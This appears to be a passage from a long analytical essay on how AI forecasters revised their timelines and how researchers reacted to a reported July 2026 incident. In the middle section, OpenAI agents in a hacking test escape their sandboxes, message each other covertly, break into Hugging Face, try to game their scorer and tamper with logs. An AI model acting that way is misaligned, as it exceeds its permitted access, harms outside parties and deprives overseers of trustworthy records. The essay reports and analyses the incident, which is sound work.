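In September 2020 Cotra posted a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, while working at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grant-making organisation. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double about every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now.

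Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does and assumed that a transformative neural network would have to be of comparable size. Larger networks need more training data, so she used the size to estimate the computation needed for training. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast training methods would improve, and how much a company would be willing to spend on one training run. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the cost of training it falls to what a company would spend.

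Suppose training takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations with the methods of 2020, and a company will pay $100 billion. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training run would have cost a million times the company's budget. She expected computation per dollar to double every 2.5 years, or grow about 32% a year, and training methods to improve by about 30% a year. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7 each year, so the run becomes affordable after about 26 years, around 2046. Cotra weighted many possible requirements, which gave her a range of dates with a median of about 2050.

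According to Astral Codex Ten's later assessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But training methods improved by 200% a year, not the 30% she had assumed. In the example, that change alone brings the date forward from 2046 to 2030. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on this component than on the other three.

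### Why her median moved to 2040

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a new median of 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that nobody would think the world was safe until 2040.

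She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance:

- AI might not have to do as much as she had thought. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research, because the resulting systems would soon help to build the rest. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist and automation made them ten times faster, they would need only one.
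- Training might be cheaper. She had assumed that the system must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, which might require training exercises lasting hours. An hour-long exercise takes 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second exercise, which is closer to how language models learn. A system that only had to write code might manage with short exercises.
- Profits from early AI products would pay for more research, and AI might do some of that research itself.
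- Deep learning had kept improving as companies used more computation, and on some tests it had beaten forecasters' expectations.
- She had underestimated what a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the example above, correcting this brings the date forward by about four years.

Cotra also gave reasons for expecting AI later, but thought them weaker. Companies had made less commercial use of language models than she had expected, and DeepMind had found in 2022 that a network of a given size should train on more data than researchers had thought. Because Cotra set the network's size by comparison with the brain, more data meant more computation and a later date. A reader objected that finding a more efficient way to train could hardly delay AI, which is a fair criticism of relying so heavily on that comparison.

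Cotra calculated that raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3. Her first two reasons for the change came mainly from thinking further about what transformative AI requires and from talking to colleagues, including Paul Christiano, rather than from new evidence.

Another reader doubted that automating researchers would speed up the work so much, because researchers spend a lot of time waiting for computers to finish experiments. If waiting takes up five of the ten years and automation makes the rest ten times faster, the work still takes five and a half years.

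Cotra also acknowledged pressures on her judgement. A large change would make her earlier forecast look bad, which gave her a reason to change it too little. But her critics and most of her friends expected AI soon, although economists and most machine learning researchers would probably have called her dates too early. She said she rarely imagined a future in which AI developed slowly. Bengio described similar pressures, but his had made him underestimate the danger.

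### *What 2026 Looks Like* and AI 2027

In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post describing year by year how he expected AI to develop. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the post read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he couldn't speculate freely in public while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland, who ranks first in a RAND forecasting programme, joined him there.

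Their scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a fictional company called OpenBrain in early 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The team's own forecasts were more cautious. The project's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed extra time for undiscovered mistakes in the model. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked with them on the timeline, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the project's forecasters expected.

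On 31 December 2025 the project published a new model. It used a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median was now late 2029. Lifland's was early 2032, more than a year later than his previous date despite the easier milestone.

Some news reports misrepresented the new dates. In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. A scenario has to choose a date, and even the most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median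 is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been slower than in their scenario. At the observed pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### METR's time horizon

The project's model relied on a measurement by METR. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. AI models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a person takes, and the AI may finish much faster. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

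GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction that March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In the January results, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

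METR's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours because its tasks are too short for the best models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks of about that length and longer. If a model solves nearly every task, that length depends on a few very long tasks or lies beyond all of them. METR has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, so one lucky success would raise a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. Claude Mythos Preview's result of 16 hours or more is therefore a rough minimum, and forecasters can't use it to tell whether the trend has changed.

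The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 170 days, and calculated that in about four years AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. A doubling every 89 days would shorten that to just over two years. The author said he wasn't very confident about extrapolating that far. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revised the author's forecast for progress in 2026 from slightly slower than in 2025 to considerably faster, partly because better AI was speeding up AI research.

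### The change of April 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave reasons of three kinds:

- **A new measurement suite.** METR's version 1.1 showed a faster trend than version 1.0.
- **New data.** Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. After also re-examining older results, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.
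- **A lowered requirement.** Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. Suppose the best model's 80% horizon is one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12.6 doublings. That is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 50 months at 4 months per doubling. Lowering the requirement to one year leaves about 11 doublings, or 44 months at the faster rate. The faster trend shortens the time by 19 months and the lower requirement by another 6, about a quarter of the total reduction. The project's model assumes that the doublings get faster, so its results differ.

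Lifland's revision supports the idea that the measurements mattered most. The project doesn't list a lower requirement for him, but his median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's. The comparison isn't exact, because a faster trend shortens a long timeline by more than a short one.

Kokotajlo may have counted some of the evidence twice. He raised his estimate of the speed of progress because of Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered his estimate of how much progress was necessary because of his impression of the same model. He could reply that the model was useful in ways METR's tasks don't measure. Cotra had also lowered her requirement in 2022, but because of an argument about automating research rather than her impression of a particular model.

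The new suite also didn't make any model more capable, so it gave the forecasters a reason to revise their dates only if version 1.1 measures the trend more accurately than version 1.0.

### August to November 2026

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reported slightly earlier dates. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

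Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, an uplift of 2. He thought that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

The starting uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4, which the authors thought was probably too high. With the other two assumptions unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 puts the automated coder in September 2027, and one of 1.2 puts it in May 2029.

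Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people who worked separately. The authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

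According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project website, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task was November 2028, and his median for a superhuman AI researcher was a month later. That order is hard to explain, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. It may come from his manual adjustments to the model's results.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed by about as much as before. In an explanation for the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed much of their disagreement about the automated coder to a "pure vibes-level difference". When a reader of the August update noted that they weren't converging, Lifland evidently replied that this was somewhat concerning. They had the same data and had built the model together, so their disagreement came largely from judgements that the data hadn't yet tested.

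The AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by late November. But in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a 50% chance that AI would carry out the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, which fits his August figures.

In November Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, who had co-founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

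Patel adds that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". That is hard to reconcile with his August forecast, which, according to the reader's comment, gave expert-level AI only a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Patel may be summarizing loosely. Headlines can also make forecasts sound earlier than they are. The headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, says experts think superintelligence may arrive "as soon as next year", which someone whose median forecast is 2035 could also accept.

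### Karpathy and Hassabis

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected AGI much later than Kokotajlo did. Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him in October 2025 under the title *AGI is still a decade away*. When asked about the bottlenecks, Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work," according to FutureSearch. He is an example of someone who builds these systems and has long timelines, but a single forecast doesn't show that he changed his view.

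Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who like Turner forecast AGI in two to three years, did revise his forecast. NDTV reported in autumn 2026 that he had previously expected AGI in three to five years. It doesn't quote him directly, date his earlier statement or give a reason for the change. Some of the difference may be due to time passing. If he said three to five years in autumn 2025, he meant 2028 to 2030. Two to three years from autumn 2026 is 2028 to 2029, so only the latest date would have moved.

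The table lists each forecast with the event the person was predicting. Kokotajlo's entries for April and August 2026 concern different milestones, so they don't show a delay of a few months.

| Name | Date of statement | Event forecast | Median or range | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | September 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Computation estimated from the brain |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | Lower requirement, cheaper training, fast progress |
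| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Extra time for unknown errors in the model |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About ten years | AI agents don't yet work well enough |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | New forecasting model |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | New forecasting model |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Faster trend, lower requirement |
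| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Faster trend |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 | Three methods agree |
| Kokotajlo | September 2026 | AI does the whole AI research process | End of 2028 | Companies are training AI to do it |
| Hassabis | Autumn 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | None reported |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None reported |

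### How a new definition can look like a new belief

In its August update, the AI Futures Project also decided that all its forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its forecasters hadn't been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed that nothing would slow it.

A change like this can move a median by a year without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without any slowdown, the automated coder has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2029. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will soon order a halt that delays everything by two years. Her overall probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. By the end of 2029 it is 0.6 × 65%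 + 0.4 × 30%, or 51%, so her median moves from the end of 2028 to late 2029.

If she then decides to forecast only what would happen without a slowdown, her median becomes the end of 2028. Someone comparing the two published dates would conclude that she had seen alarming progress, although her beliefs haven't changed. Sarma and colleagues report that wording a question about the same level of AI differently can also shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years, at least as much as Cotra's revision.

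## Reactions to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

Most of the people in the earlier cases changed their minds in different years and over different evidence, which makes it hard to compare how they weigh it. In July 2026 they all heard about the same event. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skill when they escaped the computing environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yoshua Bengio later said he now expected danger sooner, while Yann LeCun said the event didn't concern him at all.

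### What the investigators found

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, both of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they tried to establish independently what the agents had done.

The investigators looked at about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and should have had no contact with the others, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, adds that within four hours the agents had a way to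 cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed.

According to the first reports, the agents were trying to steal the test answers. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. In both accounts, the agents took over another company's computers while trying to get a good score.

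OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Christiano's new figures

Paul Christiano's reaction is the easiest to measure because he had published detailed estimates three years earlier. In *My views on doom* (April 2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15 points for systems that people build and 7 for a later takeover by systems that AI builds. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way during the same ten years. He told readers not to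 take the exact numbers seriously.

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says he also joined the company's board, but he is only a non-voting observer there. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers expressed his beliefs and didn't come from a model.

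Christiano's new figure of 15% suggests more worry than his earlier 22%, because the 15% covers only three years and the 22% had no deadline. In 2022 he had said that an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to about 40%. Spread evenly over 18 years, that is a little under 7% for any three-year period. If the chance of a takeover is 22% once such AI exists, the risk for three years comes to about 1.5%, a tenth of his new figure.

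He could have reached the 15% figure without thinking AI any more likely to turn on people than before. If he now gave such AI a 68% chance of arriving within three years, the same 22% would produce a risk of 15%. The comparison is rough, because the 22% includes takeovers that come much later, but it suggests that much of the change could come from his expecting such AI sooner.

Christiano gave two reasons for his warning. The first was that AI might soon take over AI research and speed it up enormously, and the second was that companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can. It had long seemed that, in theory, such training could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and he thought recent incidents had shown that this could really happen. He didn't single out the Hugging Face break-in in that passage, although the description fits it closely.

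Semafor calls him a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe. He did expect a fairly gradual takeoff, but his 46% chance of an irreversible mistake is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI would be made safe. His move away from expecting gradual progress had also begun before the break-in, or should have, because AI systems reached the gold-medal score at the Olympiad in 2025, and he had said beforehand that this would make him think an abrupt transition more likely.

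### Amodei and Pachocki

In 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay from early 2026, rejects two opposite positions. The first is that AI systems will do only what people train them to do. He thought years of evidence had refuted this, since models had flattered, deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. The second is that instrumental convergence must eventually lead a system trained on many different tasks to seek power.

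Amodei objected to the second position because it treats a model as having a single goal that it pursues relentlessly. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much messier. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training selects among those characters more than it gives the model a new goal. He feared instead that models would develop all sorts of odd behaviour, that some of it would be persistent and destructive, and that the damage would grow with their abilities. For instance, a model might decide that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate the other players.

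He therefore called misalignment a real risk but not inevitable or even probable, and said humanity had good odds if it acted carefully. He wanted limited laws at first, and wrote that much stronger measures would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

In September he called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that he proposed three steps and said Anthropic would take the first whether or not anyone else did. He also warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet", according to the Irish Times article *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

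He clearly changed the policy he recommended, and he had said in advance that he might. It is less clear whether the break-in was the evidence he had been waiting for. His warning about a swarm sounds like July on a larger scale, but the reason he gives in the passage that Mediafax quotes is that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, which had worried him before. He also didn't attach a new probability to the warning.

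Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published a warning in September, about rapid recursive self-improvement. Christiano cited it when he said that many people inside the companies doubt the companies can go that fast safely. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, groups Pachocki with Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, who had just said that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Pachocki is not known for an earlier estimate of the risk, so his warning is better evidence of his view in September than of a change of mind.

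### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio connected his change to the break-in more directly than anyone else. In November he told CBS News that his sense of when things could go wrong was earlier than before the Hugging Face incident, "and even earlier with the Mythos cyber capabilities". This could mean that Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring, made his date earlier still, or that it had already done so before July. Mythos had shown how good a model had become at breaking into computers, and the agents in July did it without anyone asking.

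He gave CBS neither a new date nor a probability of disaster, so the size of the change is unknown. In May, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity within ten years. In April he had thought people were more likely to use AI to set up a dictatorship than to lose control of it, and he didn't tell CBS whether the break-in had reversed that order.

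The event fit what Bengio had been saying about training. He told CBS that companies train AI much as someone might reward drivers for arriving early while trying to enforce a speed limit with roadside detectors. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and the cleverest might hack them. Bengio would rather train drivers who believe that God is always watching them. The agents' work on the scoring program and the logs comes close to hacking the detectors.

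Geoffrey Hinton said in October that the break-in "used to be the domain of science fiction", as Common Dreams reports. In November he compared it to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which he regards as a warning of worse to come. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told The Guardian, in an interview quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. By "Chernobyl" he meant an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or stops the financial system for a week. He said the world would recover and its leaders might finally pay attention.

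This forecast is unusually testable, since it runs out at the end of 2027, but it leaves unclear whether misuse would count. If a criminal gang used AI to black out a country, Hinton could say his prediction had come true, but the attack would be little evidence of whether people can control AI.

His estimate of the risk of extinction hardly changed. In September he told the BBC that Hubinger's figure of 10% in a decade was not unreasonable. His own usual figure was 10–20% over 30 years, or about 3–7% a decade if the risk is spread evenly, so he may have become more worried, but he was commenting on someone else's number. In the same November interview he said, "My gut is that we're still in control," and 444, a Hungarian news site, reports that he doesn't consider himself a doomer. He became more definite about what to do. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*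 quotes his proposal for an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require a company to prove with good statistics that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. Marcus had asked the Senate for something very similar in 2023.

### LeCun and Marcus

LeCun had left Meta by then and founded AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) interviewed him about the break-in and the incidents that followed it for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that they had got out because the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable". In May, before the break-in, he had told Axios that fears of extinction were wrong and "extremely destructive" (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). He was still saying much the same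 in October.

LeCun is partly right about the agents. OpenAI had set them a hacking test, and they tried hard to do well on it. But nobody had asked them to pool their work, attack a company unconnected to the test, or interfere with the logs. If "what they've been asked to do" means only getting a high score, LeCun has described Stuart Russell's problem of the incomplete objective.

His explanation also casts doubt on his own forecast, which relies on engineers to make AI safe. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher had said something similar that week. If one of the richest laboratories in the world couldn't keep its agents in a sandbox, there is less reason to expect laboratories to manage harder precautions. LeCun could answer that engineers already know how to build good sandboxes, and OpenAI only has to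 hire them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) goes further than LeCun. It argues that humans still control the agents, and that the agents' handlers encouraged them and then stopped watching. The second claim may well be true, but the first is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI took a week to discover whose agents they were. The article also quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND. He calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined how AI might wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but found that someone would have to want it and overcome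 great obstacles.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the wide spread in forecasts of AI catastrophe mainly shows that nobody knows how likely one is. One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, while superforecasters and other experts in another study gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She thinks the lower figure is probably nearer the truth.

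Marcus took the danger more seriously than LeCun but still rejected the forecast of human extinction. In his September article, he replied to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon, though he accepts that they will presumably become superintelligent one day. He says that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to get rid of people would need a way to kill all of them, and that he has never seen anyone explain that step well. He thinks the people who predict extinction underestimate human beings and know very little about how wars work.

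The break-in does not fill that gap, because no one has reported that the agents hurt anybody or controlled anything except computers. Marcus can therefore take the break-in seriously without raising his estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he also found Coxon's account of life inside the companies plausible and disconcerting but thought its timing was exaggerated. Moriarty reports that in October Marcus predicted that AI would cause deaths and said that vital infrastructure was exposed.

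Marcus and LeCun both say that the people who give these warnings are doing harm, but they disagree about what the harm is. Marcus says that talk of extinction has made the AI companies richer, because investors hear how powerful the technology is and put in more money. LeCun calls such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They could each be right about a different audience, but neither claim affects whether the warnings are true.

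### Who should have been surprised?

An event can favour one view over another only if the two views led people to expect different things. Nearly everyone discussed here had expected AI systems to cheat. Amodei says in his essay that models already hacked software environments, and LeCun had said in 2023 that language models were intrinsically unsafe. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Researchers who knew about those incidents had little reason to change their minds just because more agents had broken the rules, but members of the public who had never heard of such behaviour could learn a good deal from the break-in.

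Marcus had come close to predicting the break-in. In May 2023 he told Calcalist, an Israeli newspaper, that systems in which one bot directs another were a disaster waiting to happen. But he expected them to cause security holes because they don't understand security, whereas the July agents understood it well enough to get into a company that hosts much of the world's AI software. Although he was right about the kind of harm, the event shouldn't make anyone more confident in his low opinion of the technology. LeCun had said in January, according to Fortune (2026), that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. He may turn out to be right, but the agents didn't need humanlike intelligence to break in.

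The scale and the concealment are more informative. If agents merely use whatever access has been left unsecured, there is no obvious reason for hundreds of them to work together for days and tamper with the record. That behaviour is easier to explain if training has given them a strong and lasting drive to get the reward, as Bengio and Christiano feared. A sceptic can still object that agents built on the same model and given similar tests were bound to find each other's messages useful, which makes their cooperation less surprising than it would be among unrelated agents.

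Other details fit LeCun's view better. The agents were trying to learn about a scoring program, and the investigators did not cite a wish for power or survival as a motive. People discovered the break-in, outsiders examined the evidence, and the damage was limited. The event is better evidence that training produces systems that cheat persistently than that it produces systems that seek power. Christiano would reply that this distinction is not very reassuring, because a much more capable system could take control from people just to protect its reward.

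Hinton's comparison with Three Mile Island and LeCun's with jet engines are similar because both industries learned from accidents. LeCun likes to point out that turbojets became "incredibly reliable and safe" (Fortune, 2023), but accidents helped to make jet travel safe. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954, engineers learned from the wreckage how metal fatigue destroys a cabin. Three Mile Island led to stricter rules for American reactors. Both men can see the July break-in as a failure that engineers can learn from, but they disagree about whether engineers will be able to learn from every later one. Hinton told The Guardian in October that if AI takes over, people don't get a second chance.

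### The separate effect of AI that does AI research

Several of these warnings came soon after the break-in but rest partly or wholly on the prospect that AI will soon carry out AI research by itself. That prospect was the sole subject of Pachocki's warning and the first of Christiano's two reasons. Amodei had written in early 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor, since it was already writing much of Anthropic's code. Hinton told Channel 4 News in November that this step should not happen without strict rules, according to Dir.bg's *Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*.

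The break-in is almost no evidence about how soon AI will automate research. It showed that agents can work together on a hard technical problem for days, which is useful in research, but finding flaws in software is very different from designing a better neural network. Evidence about automated research also doesn't show whether the resulting systems will obey anyone. The break-in would give someone who expected very fast progress and well-behaved machines reason to worry more. Someone who already expected badly behaved machines would have more reason to worry about OpenAI's forecast that AI would automate research within 18 months.

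The two dangers become much worse in combination, and LeCun's position is weakest here because it relies on people having time to notice a fault and correct it. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, which is tolerable when models improve at today's pace. Christiano thinks six months of fully automated research could advance training methods more than the nine years since researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That would be at least 18 times as fast, so a week's delay would allow as much progress as four months do now.

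## Employers, colleagues and open letters: what makes it easier or harder to speak

Douglas Hofstadter feared AI for years before he said so publicly. A public reversal can mean that someone has a new belief, or that they have become free to state an old one. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that many executives and senior researchers in the AI industry choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

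### Why people hide a view that many share

The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he argues that people misstate what they want or believe when they expect others to punish them for the truth. Each person then sees few others who agree and underestimates how many share their view. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents.

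A few public statements can lead to many more. Suppose ten researchers all privately think AI is dangerous, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. One will speak without waiting for anyone, two need two colleagues to speak first, and the other seven need three, four, and so on up to nine. At first, only one speaks. Then one of the two who needed two colleagues retires, has less to lose, and now needs only one. She speaks, which is enough for the next person to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. A newspaper might report that ten experts had changed their minds, although their private views had stayed the same.

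The same chain can form when a colleague's warning persuades a researcher that the danger is greater than she thought. She has then changed her mind, much as Karnofsky did when he learned how little the experts' silence meant. An outsider can't easily tell whether a researcher has changed her mind or is only now voicing a view she already held. An earlier private statement of the same view suggests that she was concealing it. If she was free to speak all along and didn't, the belief is more likely to be new. Bengio, for example, had kept his university post, so no AI company was stopping him from endorsing Russell's warning in 2019, and by his own account he hadn't yet taken it to heart.

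### Five letters

Colleagues were the main obstacle at first. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher recalls starting a PhD when people were still trying to establish AI safety as a legitimate research area. Some of the suspicion remains. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares it to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

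In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, brought leading AI researchers together with safety researchers in Puerto Rico. It kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, Future of Life Institute, 2015). Researchers could therefore find out what their colleagues thought before they risked speaking publicly.

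An open letter followed on 11 January. Its signatories asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, according to Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counts more than 70 early signatories, including Stuart Russell, the president of the main scientific society for AI, and all three founders of DeepMind. The letter was easy to sign because signing it didn't require anyone to stop doing anything. Sceptics could also have accepted most of it. According to Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015), an essay from that May, sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to work on the problem, without panic or bans. If that is right, many researchers had stayed away mainly because they didn't want to be labelled believers, and less because they disagreed.

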